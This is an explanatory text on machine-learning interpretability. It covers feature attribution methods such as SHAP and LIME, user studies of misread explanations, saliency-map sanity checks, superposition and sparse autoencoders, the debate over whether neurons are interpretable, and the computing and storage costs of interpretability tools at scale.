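Feature attribution is the clearest case of an interpretability method that spread. Unlike loss curves and loss forecasts, it is meant to explain a model's individual outputs. It scores each input variable, or "feature" (such as a loan applicant's income), by how much it contributed to one prediction. Data scientists use it mainly on models trained on tables, where each row describes one person or thing and each column holds one variable. People chose and named the columns, just as programmers name functions, so users already know what each score refers to. But the method became popular before researchers had done much to check whether the scores were right or whether people could understand them.

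### How Shapley values divide up a prediction

Suppose a bank's model estimates the chance that a borrower will default. The average estimate is 10%, but for Ana, who has a low income and large debts, it is 40%. The bank wants to know how much of the extra 30 percentage points comes from each variable.

The bank can find the effect of Ana's income alone by running the model many times with her income and other applicants' debts, then averaging the results. It can do the same for her debts, using other applicants' incomes.

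| Ana's own values used | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10% |
| Income only | 20% |
| Debts only | 16% |
| Both | 40% |

If the bank adds income first, income accounts for 10 points and debts for the other 20. If it adds debts first, debts account for 6 points and income for 24. The order matters because the combination is riskier than the two separate effects would suggest. The Shapley value of a variable is its average contribution over all possible orders:

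- Income: (10 + 24) / 2 = 17 points
- Debts: (20 + 6) / 2 = 13 points

The scores always add up to the difference between the prediction and the average, here 30 points. Lloyd Shapley devised the rule to divide the winnings of a cooperative game fairly among its players. Two variables can be ordered in only two ways, but ten can be ordered in more than 3.6 million, so software usually needs shortcuts such as those in SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017.

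The scores are easy to misread. Ana's income scores 17 points, but replacing it with other people's incomes while keeping her debts the same would lower her estimate by an average of 24 points, to 16%. The scores also depend on the comparison group. If the bank compared Ana with applicants it had refused, whose average estimate was 35%, her scores would add up to 5 points instead of 30, even though the model and its prediction would be the same.

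LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016, makes many altered copies of Ana's row and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple formula to the results, usually a weighted sum of the variables, and gives more influence to the copies that are closer to the original. The weights in that formula are the scores. Because the copies are altered at random, two runs can give different scores.

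### What data scientists use the scores for

Data scientists commonly use attribution to find a variable that leaks the answer. Suppose the bank's table includes the number of letters it sent each borrower about missed payments. In old records, this number is almost enough to tell who defaulted, so the model does very well in tests. For new applicants the number is always zero, and the model is useless. Attribution would give the column a very large score, and anyone who knows how the bank works would see why.

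Christoph Molnar, who wrote the book *Interpretable Machine Learning*, recommends this use in a blog post, *Use interpretability to improve and debug your ML model*. He describes a different fault, which occurred during a contest to predict water flow at 26 places in the western United States. Predictions should have improved as the season went on, but after Molnar added weather variables, the error for the last date rose sharply. He then used permutation importance, which meant shuffling each variable's values for that date and measuring how much worse the predictions became. Shuffling the weather variables made no difference because he had accidentally left them blank for that date. The modelling software accepts blanks, so it had given no error message. Ordinary error monitoring showed that something was wrong, and the importance scores helped to find the cause.

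Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) describe how companies used such methods in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*. They interviewed 22 practitioners, 17 of them data scientists or machine-learning engineers, from 20 companies in fields such as banking, healthcare and transport. The researchers recruited people with interpretability experience through acquaintances and referrals, so the interviews can't show how common the practice was.

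The interviewees wanted to find faults in models, help people make decisions and learn about the subject, and gain trust. Many ranked variables by importance to check that a model was plausible. One said the top few were usually banal and the ranking became interesting at the fifth or sixth. An employee of a social media company had built a model mainly to learn what brought users back, and cared less about its accuracy. At a bank, sales staff wanted to know why the model had rejected a loan application so that they could turn the rejection into an approval.

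Many interviewees had tried LIME and SHAP but were often uneasy about how unstable and opaque the methods were. One found LIME "highly volatile", with very different results from run to run, and thought SHAP more consistent but still only an estimate. Interviewees also used explanations to persuade colleagues, and many said this often took priority over their own need to understand the model. According to Hong and colleagues, a few implied that including an explanation could reassure people whether or not it explained any given decision.

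### Data scientists who misread the charts

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) tested whether data scientists could use these tools to find faults. They interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their work, then built six such problems into an exercise for 11 others at a large technology company. Each participant received a table of US census data, a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, and one of two tools. Five used SHAP, and six used a generalized additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each variable so that users can inspect the model itself.

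For 10% of the high earners, the researchers had replaced their ages with 38, the average. The model therefore predicted unusually high incomes at 38, and the charts showed a spike there. Only 4 of the 11 participants questioned it. One who didn't said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Only one participant noticed that "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt." were the same category. Participants found an average of 2.5 of the six problems, even though the researchers counted any expression of doubt as finding one. They rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

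The researchers then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience, using the same data, models and tools. Fewer than 6% could accurately explain what the score axis meant on any of the three kinds of chart, and about half did not understand it at all. For roughly half of the respondents, the researchers rearranged the variable names so that the least important variables appeared most important. These respondents were less confident than the others that the model was reasonable, but they rated it about as ready for use.

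Respondents who had used machine learning for longer rated readiness lower, so experience may help. Kaur and colleagues also acknowledge that the exercise may not have been realistic enough, and that people might behave differently over a longer period.

### Heat maps that barely depended on the model

In an image, each pixel is a variable, and the attribution scores form a heat map laid over the picture. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether such maps depend on what the network has learned. If replacing the trained weights with random numbers leaves a map unchanged, the map can't explain what the network learned.

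"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" randomized the weights of Inception v3, a widely distributed image classifier, in 17 steps from the output layer back to the input. It also tested smaller networks trained on pictures of digits and clothes. Two methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, produced almost the same maps however much of the network was random. Maps from GradCAM did change, as did maps of the plain gradient, which measures how fast the output changes with each pixel. Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird was still visible after several steps, but the signs of the scores no longer matched the original ones.

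Part of the explanation is that some methods in effect multiply each pixel's gradient by its value. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, the background pixels have the value 0, so the result there is 0 whatever the gradient. The digit therefore stands out even if the gradients are random, and a viewer may conclude that the network used the right pixels. An edge detector, which uses no trained model, produced pictures strikingly similar to some of the heat maps.

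*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that whether a method passes these checks depends on the images. Its experiments used pictures with more than one object, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation passed this version of the test, as did the plain gradient. The paper adds that the correct map is generally unknown, so errors in a map are much harder to settle than errors in a profile.

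### Whether explanations reveal a faulty model

Researchers can get around the missing answer by planting a fault themselves. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, trained a network to tell birds from dogs, but put every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. When shown backgrounds with no animal in them, the network gave 97% the label of the animal they had been paired with, so it had learned to rely on the background.

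They compared maps from 15 methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, with a map of the scores expected if only the background mattered. Similarity ranged from 0.78 to 0.98, where 1 means identical. A stricter comparison gave 0.06 to 0.70, still far above the result for random scores, so the methods did reveal this fault.

The maps were much less useful for finding wrong labels. The researchers swapped the labels of 10% of the training images and compared the map for a mislabelled image with the map from a network that had learned the correct label. The maps were so similar (0.73 to 0.99) that an engineer could hardly use them to find the mistake.

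The study also tested people. Fifty-four participants played the part of quality testers at a company that sold models for recognizing dog breeds. They saw images, the model's predictions and heat maps, and rated from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend the model for sale. These were the median ratings with each of three methods:

| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
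|---|---|---|---|
| No planted fault | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relied on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained with wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Participants firmly rejected the model trained with wrong labels, but mainly because they saw that its predictions were wrong. The background fault was a better test of the maps. Most participants noticed that the map did not highlight what they expected, but some still recommended the model, and with Integrated Gradients the median recommendation was the same as for the sound model. Adebayo and colleagues caution that people may rely more on explanations when they know too little about the subject to judge the predictions themselves.

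### Which uses the defence covers

A 2021 article in ACM Queue, a magazine for software practitioners, traces such problems to a gap between what researchers optimize and what they promise. A method might aim to measure how a prediction changes relative to some baseline input, or to satisfy certain mathematical rules. Its developers then offer it for "debugging" or "trust", goals too vague to test. Users also read scores as answers to questions the method was not designed to answer. The article's examples include treating SHAP scores as the slopes of a straight-line formula, much like the mistake about Ana's income, and assuming that the pixels with the largest gradients matter most, when a gradient describes only the effect of very small changes.

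The article recommends treating these methods as diagnostic tools for specific problems, much as a doctor uses an X-ray to look for a broken bone rather than to measure general health. For example, a team could test whether a particular method can reveal that a model recognizes tennis rackets by the people holding them. The team should first make sure that simpler diagnostics can't detect the problem.

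A more practical defense of feature attribution is that even a rough score can expose a gross error. The water-flow post makes this argument and compares the scores to alarm bells. The argument is sound when the fault has a large effect on the scores, the user knows the subject well enough to find them odd, and there is another way to check. The bank can look up when it sends the letters, then remove the column and retrain. A false lead wastes some time, as it did with gprof. Kaur and colleagues' results weaken the argument somewhat, since 7 of their 11 participants accepted the spike at age 38.

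The argument does not apply when someone wants to show that a model has no fault. If the bank's table had two identical columns for the number of letters, and the model used both equally, each would get half the score. With ten near-copies, each score might be too small to stand out. A lender who wants to show that a model ignores ethnicity has the same problem, because other variables may carry much of the same information.

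It also doesn't cover explanations given to the people a decision affects. If the bank tells Ana that her income counted for 17 points, she still doesn't know how much she would have to earn to get the loan, and she can't check the figure. A doctor who has to decide on a treatment before the outcome is known can't check such figures either.

### Use in 2025 and 2026

The experiments above date from 2018 to 2021, and the tools and their users may have improved since. Recent surveys suggest that feature attribution is still popular and that many users still can't check it. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners with direct experience of explaining models. About 71% had used feature attribution in a recent project, more than any other type of method, and they named 16 techniques. When choosing a method, 53% considered its ease of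 use or documentation, 47% its popularity, and only 29% whether rigorous research supported it. About 24% had not checked whether the explanation matched the model or had assumed that it did, and 44% did not know how to check an explanation's quality.

Most respondents were still pleased with the explanations, which they said had helped significantly in 44% of cases and moderately in another 32%. Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that satisfied users may have been more willing to answer. They also note that earlier work found people were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood.

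People who work with language seem less satisfied. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (Dhaini, Müller and colleagues, 2025) reports on interviews with 15 people, most of them in industry, held between December 2023 and September 2024. Of these, 73% reported low satisfaction with current methods. LIME and SHAP can score each word of a text by changing words and observing the effect on the output, but a text has no fixed columns with agreed meanings. The two studies are too small, and their questions too different, to establish how much of the difference in satisfaction comes from the type of data. Both also rely on users' reports, so neither measures how often people now misread scores.

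Research has partly moved on from feature attribution. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to classify 617 papers from three major conferences in 2023 and 2024 that were about explaining models. Only 18% dealt with feature attribution or heat maps, while 31% dealt with concept-based methods, including sparse autoencoders, which look for concepts inside a network. About 77% of the papers proposed a new method, and 11% included a user study.

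Feature attribution has clearly spread beyond its inventors, and data scientists sometimes use its results to make decisions, such as whether to drop a column. But for most of its uses, nobody knows the error rate, and its popularity is poor evidence that the scores are right. One participant in Kaur and colleagues' study trusted SHAP because a publicly available tool "must be doing something right". If people choose a method because others use it, it can keep spreading even if no user has checked the scores.

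## Why the parts of a neural network are hard to read

Feature attribution scores a model's inputs, such as income and debts, which people chose and named. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain what happens between the inputs and the output, where the parts have no names. The analogy with profilers and debuggers is one reason to expect its tools to become routine anyway.

### The argument from analogy

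The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Profilers and debuggers became routine once the tools had matured.
2. Interpretability tools resemble profilers and debuggers.
3. Therefore, interpretability tools will become routine once they have matured.

Profilers and debuggers became routine as they matured, but they are among the methods that succeeded. Static analysers existed for decades while developers ignored many of their reports, so maturity alone does not make a tool routine. It matters more whether interpretability tools resemble profilers and debuggers, because the analogy works only if they share whatever made those earlier tools useful. A profile leads engineers to functions that people wrote, and a debugger's symbol table leads them to lines of source code.

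Interpretability tools resemble debuggers in how much they can measure and change. In a summary of *Towards Monosemanticity*, a 2023 paper from the AI company Anthropic, the researchers note that they know exactly what arithmetic every neuron performs. They can record all the activations at once, silence or stimulate any neuron, and test the network on any input.

A trained network has no source code that people wrote. OpenAI's *Introducing Activation Atlases* contrasts this with critical software, where reviewers can go through the paths in the code or even prove that it is correct. People do write the training code, but it specifies how to adjust the weights, not what the adjusted weights will do. The nearest equivalent in ordinary software is a program that survives only as machine code. A programmer once divided that program's work into functions, and an engineer can try to recover the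 division. Nobody divided up the work of a trained network, so researchers have to find a division and then show that it is the right one.

*The Beauty of Something Grown*, an essay about interpretability, compares neural networks to steam engines. For a long time people knew only that the engines worked, but scientific study eventually produced thermodynamics. The comparison gives some hope that networks will become understandable. It supports the argument above less well, because people used steam engines widely before they had the theory.

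### Superposition

Neurons are the obvious parts to start with, but many are polysemantic, which means that they respond to several things that seem unrelated. If each neuron had one meaning, researchers could read a network's activations by labeling every neuron. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) reports that some neurons do have one meaning, but that such neurons seemed rare in large language models. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao et al., 2026) still describes polysemantic neurons as widespread in language models.

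The leading explanation has been superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap. A feature here is a concept the network represents internally, not an input variable as in feature attribution. In a study of their model Claude 3 Sonnet on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's researchers treat superposition as building on a simpler hypothesis, that each feature is a direction in the space of activations.

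With two neurons, that space is a flat plane, and the two activations are the coordinates of a point on it. Suppose a network has to record whether a text mentions chess, rain or tax, and its two activations can be positive or negative. It has room for only two directions at right angles, but it can fit three at 120 degrees to one another:

- chess: (1, 0)
- rain: (−0.5, 0.87)
- tax: (−0.5, −0.87)

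If a text mentions several of these, the network adds their directions. A later layer reads a feature by multiplying each activation by the matching coordinate of that feature's direction and adding the products. For a text only about chess, the reading for rain is 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.87 = −0.5. The reading would be 0 if the chess and rain directions were at right angles, and the difference is called interference.

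| Text mentions | Activations | Chess reading | Rain reading | Tax reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Rain | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Chess and rain | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the later layer sets negative readings to zero, it recovers a feature perfectly when only that feature is present. When two features are present, both readings fall to half their proper value. When all three are present, their directions cancel out, so the network can't distinguish the text from one that mentions none of them.

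How much this matters depends on how often the features occur together. If each appears independently in 1% of texts, two or more appear together in about 0.03% of texts, so the network gains a third feature with only rare errors. If each appears in half of all texts, two or more appear together half the time, and the arrangement is nearly useless. *Toy Models of Superposition* found the same dependence in small trained networks. In one experiment, which the blog post *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* explains for general readers, a network with 30 neurons had to store 400 features. When the features were common, it used one neuron for each of 30 features and did not store the rest. As the features became rarer, it stored more of them in overlapping directions.

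A polysemantic neuron isn't proof of superposition, as the Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains. Suppose a network with two neurons stores only two features, chess and rain, in the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Both features activate the first neuron, so it looks polysemantic. But the directions are at right angles, so the features don't interfere with each other, and the network stores no more features than it has neurons.

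### How a sparse autoencoder works

If features lie in directions that don't line up with the neurons, researchers need a way to find those directions. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that they train for this purpose on recorded activations, while the weights of the original network stay fixed. It has two parts:

1. The encoder takes a list of activations, x, and calculates a score for each entry in a dictionary of possible features. It turns negative scores into zero.
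2. The decoder multiplies each entry's direction by its score and adds the results, which gives an approximate copy of x, written x̂.

The dictionary usually has many more entries than x has numbers. Training adjusts the encoder and the directions to reduce this loss:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term is the squared difference between the activations and the copy. The second adds up the scores f₁ to fₘ of the m dictionary entries, which favors describing x with few features. The number λ sets how much the second term counts. Every direction has length 1, because otherwise the autoencoder could shrink the scores just by making the directions longer.

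In the example, an autoencoder with three entries could learn the directions for chess, rain and tax. With λ = 0.1, a text about chess has a loss of 0.1 if chess gets a score of 1 and the others get 0. Lowering the chess score to 0.95 reduces the loss to 0.05² + 0.095 = 0.0975. The penalty therefore makes the scores slightly too low and the copy slightly inaccurate. Some later designs drop the penalty and limit the number of active features instead.

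In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained a sparse autoencoder on a transformer (the usual design for language models) with only one layer, and extracted many features they could interpret. The autoencoder doesn't name the features, so a person or another language model has to look at the texts where a feature is most active and write a label such as "tax".

### Doubts about the features

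The loss is lower for shorter descriptions of the activations, but the shortest description may not match how the network works. Suppose texts that mention chess often mention rain too. When a text mentions both, the activations are (0.5, 0.87), and an autoencoder can describe them with two dictionary entries at a penalty of 0.2. If the dictionary has room for a fourth entry in exactly that direction, the penalty falls to 0.1. Training would favour a "chess and rain" feature even if the network always handles the two separately.

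Researchers have found similar problems in real autoencoders. In a larger dictionary, one feature may split into several narrower ones. A specific feature may also absorb part of a general one, so that a feature for words beginning with A, for example, does not activate on some of those words. The autoencoder's copy of the activations is also imperfect, and the part it misses has no labels.

Some concepts may not be single directions. *The world inside neural networks*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, cites work that found the days of the week and the months arranged in loops, and years along a smooth curve. An autoencoder could represent the loop of months with many separate entries, but a list of those entries would leave out the order of the months, which may be what the network uses.

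A more basic doubt arose when researchers trained autoencoders on transformers with random weights, much as Adebayo and colleagues randomized weights to test heat maps. They found that the usual summary scores were often not enough to tell whether an autoencoder had captured anything the network had learned. Some features of trained models clearly did come from learning. The rest may appear because the text itself already contains many overlapping features, which a random network largely preserves. For instance, the word "tax" enters the network as the same numbers every time, so an autoencoder might find a neat "tax" feature in a network that has never learned anything about tax.

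It isn't well established that autoencoder features are easier to read than neurons. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026) notes that earlier work suggested they were, but that nobody had compared the two quantitatively.

### Why a plausible explanation can be wrong

An explanation is faithful if it describes the computation that produced the output. A label based on the texts that activate a feature may describe those texts accurately without describing the feature's effect on the output. For example, a feature that is active whenever a text mentions chess might make the names of chess pieces more likely as the next word, make formal language more likely, or have hardly any effect.

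*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a language model from Meta. The neuron makes the word "John" more likely both in a question about password cracking, where the answer is a program called John the Ripper, and in a question about who wrote the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of when the neuron activates does not mention John. Someone who read only that description would have no reason to connect the two questions, but the neuron's output makes the connection obvious.

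To test faithfulness, researchers change the network and see what happens. They first propose a circuit, a small set of parts that they think produces a certain behaviour. Then they replace the activations of everything outside the circuit with average values and measure how much of the behaviour is left:

faithfulness = (circuit alone − nothing) / (whole network − nothing)

The "nothing" baseline is the network's result when researchers replace the circuit's activations along with all the others. Suppose a network has to continue "The parents", and it scores "are" 5 points higher than "is". The gap is 1 point with every part replaced and 4.6 points with only the circuit intact, so the faithfulness is (4.6 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.9. A second test, completeness, replaces the circuit and keeps everything else. If the gap falls to 1.4 points, the same formula gives 0.1, so little of the behaviour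 depends on parts outside the circuit. A perfect circuit would score 1 on the first test and 0 on the second.

Both numbers are about which parts matter. A circuit can score 0.9 even if every label on it is wrong, because the calculation doesn't use the labels. To test a label, somebody has to use it to predict what will happen when the part is made stronger or weaker, then make the change and check.

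### Circuits made of neurons

Many researchers used sparse autoencoders because they believed that neurons were too tangled to make good circuits. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, using the task of choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". They ranked the parts by their estimated effect on the answer, using 300 pairs of sentences, and tested the highest-ranked ones on 40 other pairs. About 200 of the model's more than 450,000 neurons were enough for almost perfect faithfulness and completeness. Circuits built from autoencoder features were no smaller.

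Neurons did worse than autoencoders in earlier comparisons partly because of what researchers measured. A layer of neurons in a transformer calculates one activation per neuron, then mixes the activations into a shorter list of outputs, which earlier work used as its "neuron" baseline. Arora and colleagues used the activations instead, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. They also estimated each neuron's effect with a different method, which closed the remaining gap with autoencoders and needed one backward pass instead of ten.

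A small circuit is easier to study, but it can still be hard to read. Arora and colleagues also traced how the model answers a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Their method selected 257 neurons, and they picked out 23 by hand whose descriptions looked especially meaningful. The 23 fell into six groups, such as "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". These matched the groups that Anthropic's researchers had found in a different model using learned features. The match is some evidence that the groups are real, although Arora and colleagues knew which groups they were looking for.

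They then strengthened or weakened each group. Weakening the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states, as the label would suggest. The "state" group also had a plausible label, but changing it did not alter the model's top answer. Across 50 such questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital in most cases. Some labels therefore matched the effects of these changes, but a reader could not have told which ones would from the descriptions alone. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

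### The claim that networks are "already clean"

On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had been wrong about neurons for years. He had helped to create the field's view in 2020, when he and other researchers presented a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars as an example of unrelated concepts in one neuron. He now works at Goodfire, which would benefit commercially if networks were easy to interpret.

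Cammarata thinks the cat-and-car neuron responds to V shapes. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, it also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, while rounded shapes have the opposite effect. He attributes most other apparent mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts by detecting one pattern during training and branches out to related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which no longer contains "iy".

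Cammarata's evidence against superposition comes mainly from InceptionV1, the image classifier that contained the cat-and-car neuron. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had been easy to interpret. He retrained the network with an improved design but the same size and training data, and judged 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If a shortage of neurons forces unrelated features together, neurons in the smallest versions should have mixed them the most. He reports that these neurons covered broader concepts instead, such as cars in general where a larger network had separate neurons for particular kinds of car. This is a good test of the hypothesis, but it is limited to one family of image models and depends on his judgement of what is easy to interpret.

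For language models, Cammarata gives a preliminary estimate from Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. About 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. These figures depend heavily on the counting rule:

- A pole is one side of a neuron. If a neuron's activation is positive for one thing and negative for another, it has two poles, each with one job.
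- A pole with one main job may also have small, related offshoots.
- The result depends on how many weak activations the rule includes. One neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.
- Someone has to decide what counts as one thing, for example whether similar idioms in two languages do.

Cammarata says all this himself and warns against taking the number too seriously. He included it because early readers wanted at least a rough figure.

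The share of clean poles can be higher than the share of clean neurons. If the two poles of a neuron were independent, 90% clean poles would mean that only 81% of neurons were clean on both sides, and even those could have two unrelated meanings, one for each pole. In the example of chess, rain and tax, the first neuron is positive for chess and negative for both rain and tax, while the second is positive for rain and negative for tax. Three of the four poles have a single meaning, although the network stores three features in two neurons. A high share of clean poles therefore doesn't rule out superposition.

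The 90% is also not directly comparable with the 1.7% of neurons that Cammarata's project at OpenAI had found interpretable in 2023, as the blogger Zvi, who collected reactions to the essay, points out. The 1.7% was for GPT-2 XL, an older model with 307,200 neurons. The Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata has since looked at a random sample of 500 of that model's neurons and now thinks about 70% have one main meaning. Sampling error would be only about four points either way. Most of the increase from 1.7% to 90% therefore happened within the same model, so it must come from better tools, a looser standard or both.

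Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the standard is too loose. IBTimes UK reports that he called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", and that several of the examples still looked polysemantic to him. He also doubts that readable neurons would be enough. According to the Hindustan Times, he worries that people may understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee a complete picture. A neuron for pointed objects might be harmless alone but form part of a dangerous plan when active with one for socks. To show that a model has no hidden fault, one would have to rule out such combinations, and their number grows far faster than the number of neurons.

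Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that the new version clarifies that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which have the V shape in common. So two people could agree on which images activate the neuron and still disagree about whether it has one meaning or two. When two profilers give different results, measuring time more accurately can settle the matter, but there is no agreed unit for meanings.

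A better test of a description is whether it predicts something new. *The Beauty of Something Grown* imagines a neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin, all products of Italy. A clever reader can find a link between almost any five things, so the link alone is weak evidence. If the neuron also responds to Italian bicycles but not to otherwise similar Dutch ones, there is some reason to trust the description.

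The technical paper Cammarata had promised, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 10 November. It concludes that neurons are sparse, can be described concisely and behave predictably. The paper studies the circuits each neuron belongs to and groups them into "modes", rather than counting the neuron's meanings, and it uses random directions as a baseline. It also tests the descriptions, for example by using them to simulate a neuron's activations and to write new inputs. A description vague enough to cover everything should do badly on such tests. Cammarata wrote the paper with four others and Goodfire published it, so it is not independent confirmation.

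Some support has come from outside the company. Shone and Dunlap, both at Anthropic, studied what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This doesn't show how often a neuron adds one concept in one text and an unrelated one in another. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represented related concepts. An engineer who wanted to correct one fact would still have no single place to edit, whereas a programmer can edit a line of code.

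### Tools that work without readable parts

Some tools don't require anyone to know what the neurons mean. Suppose a team wants to use the activations of the two-neuron network to detect texts about tax. It labels a set of texts "tax" or "not tax" and trains a probe on their activations. The probe might learn to calculate −0.5 times the first activation minus 0.87 times the second, and to report tax when the result is above 0.25. The result is 1 for a text about tax alone, and −0.5 for one about chess or rain alone. For tax and one other topic it is 0.5, so the probe is still right. Of the eight possible combinations of the three topics, the probe fails only when all three are present. The team can measure its error rate on labelled texts without knowing that the first neuron is polysemantic.

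A probe is more like a loss forecast than a debugger in that engineers can check it against known answers without a theory of the network's parts. A successful probe does not show that the network uses the information the probe detects, but that may not matter to a team that only wants an alarm.

A probe is much less useful for diagnosis. An engineer can use one to detect that a text is about tax, but not to find out why the network gave a wrong answer about tax or which weights to change. Someone must also choose the property in advance and find labelled examples of it to train the probe, so nobody can train a probe for something they haven't thought to look for.

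## What model size does to the cost of interpretability

People who doubt that interpretability will become routine often point to scale, because methods that work on a small network may be too expensive for a large one. The word covers five different costs:

- Computing: running the model, and training extra networks such as sparse autoencoders on its activations.
- Storage: keeping those activations.
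- Human time: labelling the parts, reading the results and testing explanations.
- Repetition: doing all this again for each new model.
- Access: getting activations out of the software and hardware that run the model.

Only the first two depend directly on the number of weights. Human time may depend more on how long the prompts and answers are, and access depends largely on who owns the model.

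### Storage and computing

Suppose a team wants to study a transformer with 64 layers, each of which outputs 5,120 activations per token. At two bytes per activation, storing the activations for one token takes 64 × 5,120 × 2 = 655,360 bytes, though the token itself is usually only a few letters. Storing them for a billion tokens takes about 655 terabytes.

A billion tokens is a modest amount for this kind of work. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) used about 16 billion for its largest run on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. With that many tokens, the 64-layer example would need about 10.5 petabytes (10,500 terabytes) of storage, or twice that for a tool that, like the one in *Circuit Tracing*, needs both the input and the output of each layer's neurons.

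The team could avoid storing activations by rerunning the model whenever it needs them, much as automatic differentiation programs recalculate values to save memory. But Ameisen and colleagues found that training went significantly worse unless they shuffled the tokens, and shuffling is easier with a large stored collection. A team that needs only one layer can store a 64th as much, or about 10 terabytes per billion tokens.

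Storage for activations also grows more slowly than the model. Doubling the width of every layer roughly quadruples the number of weights, because there are twice as many neurons and each gets twice as many inputs, but it only doubles the number of activations.

For computing, Ameisen and colleagues estimate what it would take to train their tool on two open models from Google:

| Model | Features | Training tokens | Hours on one H100 (an NVIDIA GPU) |
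|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion weights | 2 million | 1 billion | 210 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion weights | 5 million | 3 billion | 3,844 |

The second run needs about 18 times as much computing for a model 4.5 times as large. The team chose to use 2.5 times as many features and 3 times as many tokens, which accounts for most of the increase, a factor of 7.5. The larger model accounts for the remaining factor of about 2.4. At $3 an hour, the two runs would cost about $630 and $11,500, which many university groups could afford. The run on Claude 3.5 Haiku used 30 million features. If computing time rose only with features and tokens, that run would have taken about 123,000 hours, or about 32 times as long as the larger Gemma run.

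Google DeepMind has trained such tools for whole families of models. In 2024 it released Gemma Scope, a set of more than 400 sparse autoencoders for the versions of Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion weights and some layers of the 27-billion-weight version. Gemma Scope's successor covers all sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion weights. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that producing the successor required storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than 1 trillion weights, at least 37 times as many as the largest Gemma 3 model has.

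The largest model had 27 billion weights in both Gemma Scope releases, so larger models don't explain why the project grew. According to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the new release has autoencoders for every layer of every model size, tools that span several layers, and versions for the chat models. Covering everything is expensive, but a team with one question may need only a small part of it.

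### Repeating the work for each model

A sparse autoencoder learns the directions that one model uses. A model trained from different random starting weights usually ends up with different directions, so a dictionary in which the direction (1, 0) stands for chess may be meaningless for it. Google's *Gemma Scope* documentation therefore offers a new set of autoencoders for Gemma 3 and keeps the original set for people who still work with Gemma 2.

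Some of the work carries over when two models are closely related. Developers make a chat model by training a general language model further, and Google DeepMind made the autoencoders for its chat models by further training the ones for its general models.

A debugger also needs a new symbol table whenever the program changes, but the compiler produces one automatically when it compiles the program. An interpretability team has to train its dictionary separately and then label it. If a company replaced its model every six months and the team needed four months to prepare its tools, they would be ready for only a third of each model's working life.

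### How circuit tracing works

Circuit tracing is a method for explaining how a model produced one token of output. Each layer of a transformer usually has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a block of neurons, which processes each token separately. Ameisen and colleagues replace the neurons with features that are easier to label, then trace how those features affect one another:

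1. They train a substitute for the neurons, called a cross-layer transcoder. A sparse autoencoder copies a list of activations, while a transcoder takes what goes into a block of neurons and predicts what comes out, using only a few active features. In the cross-layer version, a feature can contribute to the output of its own layer and of every later one.
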